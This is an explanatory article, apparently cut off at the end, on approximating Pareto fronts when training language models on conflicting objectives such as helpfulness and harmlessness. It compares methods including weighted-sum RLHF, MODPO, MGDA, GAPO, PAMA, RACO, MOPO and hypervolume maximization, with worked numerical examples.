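# Approximating a Pareto front when training language models on conflicting objectives

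## What a Pareto front is for a language model

A Pareto front is the set of best available trade-offs between conflicting aims. Engineers use it to balance a product's cost against its failure rate, and drug designers use it to balance a medicine's potency against its side effects. For a large language model (a program that writes text in response to a prompt), the conflicting aims include helpfulness, harmlessness, humor and faithfulness to a source. Past a certain point, developers can get more of one only by accepting less of another.

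*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". A model could suggest tax evasion, which is helpful because it would lower the bill but harmful because it is illegal. Or it could suggest moving to a country with a lower tax rate, which harms nobody but is useless to most people. Many other answers lie between these two, and whoever trains the model has to decide where its answers should fall.

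### Policies, reward models and training

In training, a language model is a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Researchers write p(y | x; θ) for the probability of response y to prompt x, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An objective is one quality that developers want to increase, such as helpfulness. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers collect preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as the raters would.

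Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · log[ p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀) ]

The first term is the score of response y. The second is a penalty for moving away from θ₀, the model before this stage of training. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty. β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a policy can learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

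Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the response the rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected, compared with the starting model.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with either method. LoRA freezes each original parameter matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, giving a new matrix W = W₀ + BA. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that such a correction has nearly 20 million parameters for one model of seven billion.

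RLHF in this form trains the model to raise a single score. With several objectives, there are several reward models, and the same response can score high on one and low on another.

### Dominance and the front

The reward vector of a policy π is J(π) = (J₁(π), …, J_m(π)), where m is the number of objectives and Jᵢ(π) is the average score of the policy's responses on objective i.

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the same definition with the signs flipped, because it minimizes its objectives. Dominance doesn't depend on which objective matters more, so it often leaves two policies unranked. For example, if one is more helpful and the other more harmless, neither dominates. Mathematicians call a ranking that allows such unranked pairs a partial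 order.

The Pareto set consists of all the policies that no attainable policy dominates, and the Pareto front consists of their reward vectors. Both are named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Emmerich and Deutz note that Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier. A policy is a point in a space with millions or billions of dimensions, one for each parameter, while its reward vector is a point in a space with two or three. Two policies that phrase everything differently can correspond to the same point on the front.

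Suppose that a developer can attain only four policies, with these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Policy B beats policy C on both objectives, so B dominates C and nobody who cares about these two qualities has a reason to use C. Neither A nor D dominates C, because A is less harmless than C and D is less helpful. None of A, B and D dominates another, because switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other. The Pareto set is therefore A, B and D, and the front is the three points (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8).

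Whether a policy is on the front depends on which other policies are attainable. If someone trained a fifth policy that scored (0.75, 0.65), it would dominate B, and B would drop off the front even though B itself had not changed. When researchers plot a front from an experiment, it is the front of the policies they tried, and they can't tell from the plot whether better ones exist.

### Why people want different points

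Policies A, B and D remain because none of them dominates another. A person can choose among them by deciding how much each objective counts. This decision is usually written as a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. (These weights are unrelated to a network's parameters, which are also called weights.) Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted sum, a single number for ranking policies.

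Much of the literature calls the weight vector a "preference", which is what the word means in "a Pareto front of preferences". Each point on the front is a trade-off that someone might prefer. Zhong and colleagues give the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards of their work and want information about it. A developer who ships one model to both groups chooses a single trade-off for them, which may lie on the front or behind it.

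In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show how a model's responses change along the front. They trained a model to follow a weight vector, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and several others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the reader should check local laws and get the proper licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so most people would find the refusal silly, which shows that a policy at the end of a front can be one that hardly anybody wants.

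Differences in weights also cause trouble earlier, when raters label the training data. In the opening figure of *Panacea*, raters compare two responses to a prompt and agree on which is better on each objective, but disagree on which is better overall. They disagree because they weigh the objectives differently, not because anyone made a mistake, and a single overall label requires this weighing without recording it.

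The four policies show the mechanism in numbers. Let the first rater have weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second rater 0.3 and 0.7. Both accept every score in the table above, so on each single objective they agree completely. Their weighted sums come out like this, with the average of their two weight vectors in the last column:

| Policy | First rater (0.8, 0.2) | Second rater (0.3, 0.7) | Average weights (0.55, 0.45) |
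|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.655 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.555 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.525 |

The first rater wants policy A and the second wants policy D. The average weights select B, which is the first choice of neither.

Zhong and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that raters agree on each individual objective, that each rater's overall judgement follows a weighted sum of the objectives, and that the chance of picking a response depends on the difference in scores according to the Bradley–Terry model. If each rater labels some share of the data, the target of RLHF on the pooled labels is the policy that is best for the average of the raters' weight vectors, weighted by share. That average may not match any actual rater's weight vector. In support, they cite the low agreement between raters that Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported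 in 2022 for helpful-and-harmless data.

The proof starts from the sum of the raters' own objectives. In practice, developers fit one reward model to the mixed labels, and that model will only roughly match the average. Also, a policy that matches no rater does not necessarily serve the raters badly. Policy B is the second choice of both raters, and accepting it loses the first rater 0.10 and the second only 0.02.

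### Why the front can only be approximated

With four policies, anyone can find the front by hand, but real fronts usually contain infinitely many points. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) points out that this makes listing the solutions impossible. The same holds for language models because policies can be mixed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether policy A or policy B answers each prompt. The combination is itself a policy that scores (0.8, 0.45) on average, and none of the original four dominates it. Changing the coin's bias can produce any point on the line between A and B.

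Each point also takes hours to train. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues ran RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter model separately for each of eleven weight vectors on two objectives. The runs took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or a little over nine hours each. Adding objectives increases the total quickly, because an even grid then contains many more weight vectors. Zhong and colleagues tested their method on 21 weight vectors for three objectives and 126 for five, in steps of 0.2. For ten objectives they used coarser steps of 0.25 and still had 715. At nine hours a run, training a separate policy for each of those 715 would take more than 6,000 hours of processor time.

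A policy's true average covers every prompt that users might send and every response that the policy might give, so researchers estimate it from a sample. Mukherjee and colleagues evaluate their policies on 200 prompts. During training they use small random batches, and they prove that the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Sampling errors can change which policies seem to lie on the front. Policy B beats policy C by 0.1 on each objective, so an error slightly larger than 0.1 on either objective would be enough to hide that B dominates C.

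More data does not remove every measurement error. Miettinen and colleagues warn that the real Pareto set may remain unknown if an objective function only approximates some unknown function. Every reward model is such an objective, since it approximates the judgement of human raters. Even an exact front for the reward models' scores could differ from the front that human scores would give.

Training may also stop before it gets to the front. It improves a policy by many small changes to the parameters, each of which depends only on what the objectives do nearby. Miettinen and colleagues note that in practice such methods usually find only locally Pareto-optimal solutions, ones that nothing in their neighborhood dominates. Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, use a related condition that is easier to check. A Pareto-stationary point is a point in training from which no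 small change of parameters improves every objective at once. For smooth objectives f₁, …, fₙ this means that some weight vector β satisfies

β₁∇f₁ + β₂∇f₂ + … + βₙ∇fₙ = 0

where ∇f₁ is the gradient of the first objective, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. With two objectives, the gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, unless one of them is zero. Any small step that helps one objective then hurts the other, at least to a first approximation.

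Every Pareto-optimal point satisfies this condition when the objectives are smooth. Roy and colleagues can also rely on the converse, that every point satisfying the condition is Pareto-optimal, because they assume that the objectives they minimize are strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The objectives used to train neural networks generally don't have this shape. A developer can therefore train until every further small step involves a trade-off and wrongly conclude that the policy has reached the front, when a policy with quite different parameters dominates it.

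### Dots, curves and the moment of choice

An approximation of the front can be a finite set of policies or a family of policies indexed by weights. With a finite set of, say, five policies, a user whose ideal trade-off falls between them has to use a nearby one. A family is a procedure that takes any weight vector and returns a policy for it. Zhong and colleagues favor the family because a single model can then represent infinitely many solutions. But the policies it returns are not guaranteed to be on the front, so researchers still have to check it at particular points. Lee and colleagues, for example, check theirs at eleven weight vectors for two objectives and thirteen for three.

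These forms of approximation correspond to different views of when the decision maker, the person whose priorities count, should state them. Optimization researchers classify their methods by this timing, and Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three approaches. In an a-priori method, the decision maker states priorities first, for instance as weights, which rank all solutions in a single order, and the algorithm looks for the best one. In an a-posteriori method, the algorithm uses only the partial order of dominance to find a spread of solutions that do not dominate each other, and the decision maker chooses after seeing the trade-offs. In an interactive method, the decision maker gives feedback several times while the algorithm runs.

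The standard complaint about a-priori methods is that people have to commit too early. Miettinen (1998), in *A Priori Methods*, a chapter of a textbook on nonlinear multiobjective optimization, observes that decision makers may not know beforehand what is possible or how realistic their expectations are. Someone who asks for 0.8 helpfulness and 0.2 harmlessness does not know before training what results those weights will produce. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the link between weights and results is often complex because reward functions and policies are nonlinear.

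A-posteriori methods avoid this but require more solutions. Roy and colleagues think these methods become less workable as objectives multiply, because a representative sample of the Pareto set gets too large for anyone to look through. A person can reasonably choose among three policies but not among several hundred.

Interactive methods are meant to avoid both problems. According to Miettinen and colleagues, they save computation because the algorithm only has to produce solutions in the region that interests the decision maker, and they let people learn what is attainable and change their minds. Mukherjee and colleagues list interactive methods for language models as future work.

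A model that developers train once and users then steer with a weight vector is hard to place in this classification. It hardly fits Emmerich and Deutz's definition of a-priori, since nobody states any weights before the optimization. Mukherjee and colleagues call it a-priori because it needs weights before it can produce a response, and their usage reflects a real constraint, since the user must choose weights without first seeing the solutions available. But the user can also try some weights, read the response and try others, which resembles an interactive method. Below, "a-priori" covers any method that needs the weights before it produces a solution, whether at training or at use.

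This leads to three positions on what to train. The first is to train one policy for every user, with someone choosing the balance between the objectives, or a rule for finding it, before training begins. Mukherjee and colleagues take the second position, which is to train a set of policies spread out along the front and let someone choose among them afterwards. They do this by maximizing hypervolume, the area or volume of outcomes that the set dominates. Zhong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues take the third, which is to train one weight-conditioned model that takes the weight vector as an input and changes its responses accordingly.

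## The case for training one compromise

Training a single policy for everyone is the most common way to use human feedback, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023). They want to move past this approach, but they accept that one policy can serve most users if the raters resemble the people who will use the model.

The best argument for a single policy is probably that a developer can test it properly. Before a release, testers try to get harmful answers out of the model, and with one policy they can spend all their effort on the version users will get. If the model had eleven weight settings, a prompt that drew no harmful answer at one setting might draw one at another, so the testers would have to do their work eleven times. They would also need to check that each setting has its intended effect, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note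 in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that no widely used method exists for measuring this.

Harmlessness also differs from most other objectives in who bears the consequences. Someone who asks for more humor and less detail mostly affects only themselves, but someone who turns harmlessness down may want help with hurting other people. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness alone, the share of harmless responses on their safety test fell from 69% to 39%. A developer who lets users put all the weight on helpfulness has in effect released the helpfulness-only model too.

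Finally, users find it as hard as anyone else to choose weights before seeing the results. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, observe that users seldom state explicit weights. A developer, however, can train a policy, measure it and adjust the weights before anyone depends on the result.

Developers still have to find the compromise. They can fix each objective's weight in advance, let an algorithm balance the objectives during training, or set minimum scores for some objectives and maximize another.

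### Weighted sums

Multi-objective RLHF changes ordinary RLHF in one place, by replacing the single score with a weighted sum. For a weight vector w and a list of reward models r = (r₁, …, r_m), training raises the average of

w·r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where w·r is short for w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term is the usual KL penalty.

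This problem has an exact solution on paper:

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( w·r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted sum. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives w·r = β log(π_w/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the training objective turns its average for a prompt into

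β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w is the best policy.

If the starting model gives equal probability to three answers to the earlier prompt about lowering taxes, the ideal policies for three weight settings are those shown in the table. The weight for helpfulness comes first in each setting.

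| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.1 | Weights (0.8, 0.2), β = 0.1 | Weights (0.5, 0.5), β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade taxes | 1 | 0 | 11% | 73% | 31% |
| Move abroad | 0 | 1 | 11% | 0.2% | 31% |
| Claim every legal deduction | 0.7 | 0.7 | 79% | 27% | 38% |

With equal weights and a small penalty, the policy usually recommends legal deductions. Moving 0.3 of the weight to helpfulness makes tax evasion the most likely answer. A larger penalty β keeps the policy near its starting point whatever the weights are, so the compromise depends on β as well.

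Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response. Multi-objective RLHF therefore approaches π_w by trial and error, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Zhou and colleagues' multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) aims at the same π_w without reinforcement learning.

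MODPO needs preference comparisons on one objective, say helpfulness, and reward models for the others. Zhou and colleagues solve the rearranged equation above for the helpfulness score, which expresses it through π_w and the remaining rewards. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. With harmlessness as the only other objective, this leaves the following loss for a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

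−log σ( (1/w_help) · [ β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − w_harm · (r_harm(y⁺) − r_harm(y⁻)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Without the factor 1/w_help and the last term, this would be the ordinary DPO loss. The last term is the margin, which accounts for harmlessness.

For example, suppose both weights are 0.5, and the chosen response is one point more helpful but two points less harmless than the rejected one. Its weighted sum is then 0.5 lower. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparison would make the chosen response more likely, but the ideal MODPO policy makes it less likely relative to the rejected one, because the margin more than offsets the rater's choice.

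Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF on safety and long-form question answering. Excluding reward model training, one MODPO policy took 4.0 hours of processor time for safety, against 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF, and 9.4 hours against 34.0 for question answering. The difference in quality was less clear. When reward models stood in for human raters on the safety task, MODPO did better on helpfulness and multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suspect that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because a policy can refuse to answer. With real human comparisons, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, they describe MODPO's front as marginally better.

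The MODPO paper trains a set of policies, one for each weight vector, but it also notes that anyone who knows the target weights can train just one policy and treat the weights as a setting to tune. MODPO's lower compute requirement helps here too, since a developer who dislikes the first compromise can train another in a few hours.

### Balancing the objectives during training

Multi-objective RLHF keeps the same weights on its objectives at every step of training. When the objectives' gradients conflict, a step that raises the weighted sum can lower one of them. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, chooses new weights at each step to avoid this.

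MGDA finds the shortest vector among all convex combinations of the gradients, meaning α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m with non-negative α's that sum to one. It then moves the parameters in that direction.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two objectives, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). To a first approximation, a small step improves an objective if the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient is positive. The average of the gradients is (−0.5, 0.5). Its dot product is −0.5 with g₁ and 1.5 with g₂, so a small step in that direction worsens objective 1 and improves objective 2.

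To find the shortest combination, let α be the weight on g₁. The combination is (3α − 2, 1 − α), and its squared length is

(3α − 2)² + (1 − α)² = 10α² − 14α + 5

The combined gradient is shortest at α = 0.7, where it equals (0.1, 0.3). Its dot product with g₁ is 0.1, and with g₂ it is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so both objectives improve. Fixed weights could also do this, but only with a weight on objective 1 between 0.667 and 0.714, and that range shifts whenever the gradients change.

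The combinations form a line segment from g₁ to g₂, and the shortest vector runs from the origin to the closest point on that segment. If that point lies between the ends, the vector meets the segment at a right angle, so every point on the segment has the same dot product with it. This includes g₁ and g₂, so the two gains are equal. If the shortest vector has length zero, the policy is at a Pareto-stationary point.

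Li and colleagues think MGDA's equal gains are a weakness. If a model is already nearly as harmless as it can be but not very helpful, MGDA improves helpfulness only as fast as harmlessness. An objective close to its peak also tends to have a short gradient, and the shortest combination gives short gradients the most weight, so MGDA may favor the objective with the least room to improve.

Their method, gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), divides each gradient by its length, or by its squared length in a second version, before looking for the shortest combination. In the example, the first version gives (0.053, 0.224). The gains are now 0.053 for objective 1 and 0.118 for objective 2, in the same ratio as the lengths of the original gradients. Dividing by length also makes the units of the reward models irrelevant. With exactly two objectives, though, the shortest combination of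 the two equally long rescaled gradients is always halfway between them, so the first version amounts to giving them fixed, equal weights.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. The table gives average scores and the share of harmless responses on one of their two test sets. Safe RLHF is an older method that limits harm through a constraint.

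| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, first version | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

GAPO dominates MGDA here, mostly by scoring higher on harmlessness, and also on the second test set. The same reward models provided the training signal and scored the results, which favors any policy that has learned their quirks. But GAPO also beat Safe RLHF when GPT-4o judged the responses. About 16% of GAPO's responses still counted as harmful, so balancing the objectives does not guarantee safety.

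A variant called P-GAPO takes a weight vector and applies it to the rescaled gradients. It did better than multi-objective RLHF when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse when the weight was 0.2 or 0.8. In this test, it therefore had no advantage for a developer who wants a compromise that strongly favors one objective, such as harmlessness.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) focuses more on reducing computation. MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective, with one entry for every parameter, and the computation needed to compare them grows with n²d for n objectives and d parameters. The paper's method, PAMA, replaces the gradients with advantages. An advantage is a single number for how much better an action (the choice of the next piece of text) turned out than the policy's average.

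PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses weights that minimize an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient. The weights affect this bound only through the weighted sum of the advantages, which is easy to minimize by giving all the weight to the smallest advantage. If an action has advantages of 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.8 for humor, harmlessness gets all the weight and the combined advantage is 0.2. If the advantage for harmlessness were zero, the combined advantage would also be zero, whatever the advantage for humor. PAMA can therefore be read as reinforcing an action only when every objective favors it.

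He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the loss is smooth and the rewards are bounded. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a single objective with a zero gradient makes a point Pareto-stationary, and an objective's gradient in PAMA's loss is zero whenever its advantages are all zero.

Their experiments used three models and always paired another reward with response length:

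| Model | Parameters | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | Positive film reviews, length |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Humor, length |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | Harmlessness, length |

PAMA's training curves ended above those of multi-objective RLHF and MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA that takes less compute. In the humor test, multi-objective RLHF raised length but barely improved humor, while MGDA-UB got worse at both. However, length conflicts only mildly with the other objectives, since a film review can be both long and positive. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare when objectives conflict as strongly as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

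The claim that older gradient methods are infeasible for large models also looks too strong. Li and colleagues saved memory by computing gradients only for the model's last layer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a method related to MGDA on models with four and eight billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs.

The RACO method starts from a weight vector that the developer chooses. It computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's preference comparisons, so it needs no reward models. At each step it forms the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favors whichever objectives would otherwise do worst. The correction is a combination of the objectives' gradients. RACO caps each objective's coefficient in this combination at the objective's weight, to keep an objective that the developer cares little about from dominating.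 A constant c, below one, sets the length of the correction relative to the weighted gradient.

With equal weights in the two-parameter example, the weighted gradient is the average (−0.5, 0.5), which worsens objective 1. RACO with c = 0.4 changes the step to about (−0.22, 0.5), which worsens objective 1 less than half as fast. With c = 0.8, the step is about (0.07, 0.5) and both objectives improve. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for some of their models and up to 0.8 for others, so RACO sometimes only reduces the harm to an objective without eliminating it.

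RACO was tested on summaries of Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The objectives were quality and conciseness, and in 60% of the 92,858 training examples the better summary was longer. RACO's Pareto front lay outside those of two other methods that need no reward models, including a plain weighted sum of DPO losses. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO made Llama's summaries more concise as well as better.

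The safety results were more mixed. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with the same two methods on four versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using GPT-5.1 as a judge that put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time across the eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71% of the time, falling below half in three of the eight.

### Where these methods stop

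The proofs for MGDA, GAPO and PAMA concern Pareto-stationary points, which need not be on the Pareto front. For instance, training could stop at policy C from the four-policy example if policy B has very different parameters and the policies in between are worse than either.

A Pareto-stationary point may also be a compromise that nobody wants. The policy that Li and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone refuses most prompts. If such a policy had maximized harmlessness, the gradient for harmlessness would be zero. MGDA would then put all its weight on harmlessness and take a step of length zero, so the policy would keep refusing most prompts even if a small loss of harmlessness could make it much more helpful. Chen and colleagues make the more general criticism that MGDA may stop at arbitrary points that do not reflect the trade-off a user asked for.

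RACO addresses this complaint by making the result depend on the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the weighted sum of the losses, so ordinary training on that sum could have converged there too. RACO can still help by converging faster or by reaching a better one of the many stationary points. But it requires the developer to choose weights, which MGDA had seemed to make unnecessary.

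### Minimum scores instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how harmless a model must be than how to weigh harmlessness against other objectives. Agnihotri and colleagues base multi-objective preference optimization (MOPO) on this idea. MOPO maximizes one primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring each of the others to stay above a threshold.

Moving the threshold traces out the front. Suppose that a developer wants the most helpful of the four policies that is harmless enough:

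| Harmlessness must be at least | Policies that qualify | Most helpful of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 0.5 | B, C, D | B |
| 0.7 | D | D |
| 0.9 | none | no solution |

Policies A, B and D are each selected at some threshold, but C never is, because B is more helpful and meets every threshold that C meets. If the developer can also mix policies by a coin toss, intermediate thresholds select points on the lines that connect A, B and D. The method can fail when two policies are equally helpful and both clear the threshold, because nothing in the problem favors the more harmless one.

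Thresholds and weights are closely related. MOPO works with the probability that a rater prefers a response to another sampled response, written p(y) for the primary objective and q(y) for a constrained one. For a given threshold, the solution has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( [p(y) + λ q(y)] / τ )

where τ sets the strength of the KL penalty and λ is a multiplier that training adjusts. If the policy falls short of the threshold, λ rises, and if the policy clears it easily, λ falls. This is the same formula as the ideal solution for a weighted sum. A multiplier of 3, for example, has the same effect as weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with a quarter of the penalty. The developer states a result and training finds the weights that produce it.

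Estimates from limited data can make a policy appear to meet a threshold when it doesn't. MOPO therefore applies the threshold to a pessimistic estimate of the score, which is a sensible precaution for a safety requirement.

In practice, however, MOPO's thresholds change during training. Agnihotri and colleagues say that suitable values are unknown beforehand, so at regular intervals they reset each threshold to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. If the fraction were 0.9 and the policy had scored 0.8, the next threshold would be 0.72. If the policy then slipped to 0.72, the following threshold would be about 0.65. This may help to explore the front, but a developer who wants a guaranteed level of harmlessness would have to keep the threshold fixed.

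MOPO was tested with three objectives on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humor and 0.17 for harmlessness on a normalized scale. MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08, so MOPO dominated it. MOPO did not dominate Rewards-in-Context, a steerable model, which scored lower for helpfulness and humor but slightly higher for harmlessness, at 0.20.

Training with a fixed limit can leave an objective almost unimproved. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness while constraining a measure of harm to stay below zero. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it more than doubled the helpfulness score but barely changed harmlessness. They suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier on harm shrank quickly and harmlessness then had little effect on training. Once a policy meets a constraint, the constraint doesn't push it to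 improve further. Li and colleagues also write the limit as applying to every response, yet nearly a third of the trained policy's responses counted as harmful.

### Whether users should be able to adjust harmlessness

Critics of the single policy say that it hides a choice about whose priorities count. Multi-objective RLHF has an explicit weight vector, although users rarely see it. MGDA computes the weights from the gradients, so nobody chooses them. In MOPO, they follow from the thresholds and the choice of primary objective. Li and colleagues warn that standard RLHF risks sidelining the preferences of underrepresented groups. Zhou and colleagues argue that groups should have different policies because they rank the objectives differently.

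This is a fair objection to a single policy, but it doesn't show that users should control every objective. A developer can set a floor for harmlessness and let users choose among the policies above it. A floor of 0.5 rules out policy A but leaves B and D. The rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 can then have D, worth 0.65 to that rater, instead of the compromise B, worth 0.63. The rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would prefer A, worth 0.78, but gets B, worth 0.68, the same as under the single compromise.

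The developer still chooses the floor on the weights for everyone, and setting it too high would favor excessive refusal. The policy that refused most prompts would pass almost any test of harmlessness. But the developer has a better reason to impose this decision than one about humor or length, because a harmful answer often hurts people who didn't ask for it.

MOPO's thresholds also apply to averages over many prompts, so a developer could meet an average harmlessness floor of 0.5 by sending one third of prompts to policy A and the rest to policy B. The first rater would prefer this mixture to B alone, since it is worth about 0.71. But a third of the answers would come from a policy with an average harmlessness of 0.3, which the floor was supposed to rule out. A useful floor would have to hold for each policy on offer, and preferably for each kind of dangerous request.

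Testing then becomes harder again, because a developer with two policies above the floor has to test both. If a model accepts any weight vector, the developer has to show that the floor holds at every setting a user could choose, and tests can cover only some of them.

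## Training a set of policies by maximizing hypervolume

A developer can test every policy in a fixed set before release. Mukherjee and colleagues use their algorithm HaM, which needs no weight vector, to train all the policies in such a set jointly.

A developer could also get a set of policies by running MODPO or multi-objective RLHF once for each weight vector on a grid. But evenly spaced weights don't necessarily give evenly spaced policies. In the tax example, moving 0.3 of the weight to helpfulness raised the probability of recommending tax evasion from 11% to 73%, so a coarse grid would miss the policies in between. Elsewhere on a front, a dozen weight vectors might give nearly the same policy. HaM doesn't need a grid because it scores the set as a whole.

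HaM dates from December 2024. The news list on Mukherjee's website includes it only as a preprint, alongside papers that conferences had accepted.

### The area that a set covers

HaM scores a set of policies by its hypervolume, the area or volume of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1 and a reference point at (0, 0), a policy at (0.8, 0.3) dominates every outcome in a rectangle 0.8 wide and 0.3 high, which has an area of 0.24. A policy at (0.4, 0.7) dominates an area of 0.28. The two rectangles overlap in an area of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which the hypervolume includes only once, so together the policies dominate 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.40.

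Two copies of a policy at (0.6, 0.5) cover an area of only 0.30, because the second copy adds nothing. Adding one such policy to the original pair raises the area from 0.40 to 0.44, because it fills part of the notch between the pair's rectangles.

Hypervolume therefore increases when policies get better and when they spread out. *Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization* (Deist, Grewal and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that a set with the largest possible hypervolume lies on the Pareto front. The reference point still affects which points on the front such a set contains.

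### From rewards to an area

HaM begins with a dataset of prompts and responses. A reward model for each objective scores every response, and HaM computes this average for each policy and objective:

L_j(θ) = average over the dataset of r_j(x, y) · log p(y | x; θ)

Here r_j is the reward for objective j. This quantity is a reward-weighted log-likelihood. Raising it makes the responses in the dataset more likely, with more weight on those with high rewards. If every reward were 1, maximizing it would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The policy doesn't generate any responses during training, so HaM needs no reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

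A log-probability is never above zero, so with non-negative rewards L_j isn't either. HaM turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

v_j = max( (L_j + z) / z, 0 )

The developer chooses z, a positive number. With z = 100, a policy with log-likelihoods of −20 for helpfulness and −70 for harmlessness has scaled scores of 0.8 and 0.3. A log-likelihood of −130 would give a score of 0. Small improvements don't change a score that has been cut off at 0, so they give no training signal, and z has to be large enough to prevent this.

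With two policies and two objectives, the hypervolume is

v₁₁v₁₂ + v₂₁v₂₂ − min(v₁₁, v₂₁) · min(v₁₂, v₂₂)

where v₁₂ is the scaled score of policy 1 on objective 2. This is the same calculation as above, the two rectangles minus their overlap. For K policies and J objectives, it becomes

Σ_S (−1)^(|S|−1) · Π_j min_{k in S} v_kj

The sum runs over every non-empty group S of policies, and |S| is the number of policies in the group. For each group, the formula takes the lowest score on each objective and multiplies these together, which gives the volume that all members of the group cover. It adds the volumes for single policies, subtracts them for pairs, adds them for triples and so on, a technique known as inclusion–exclusion. For the three policies above, this gives

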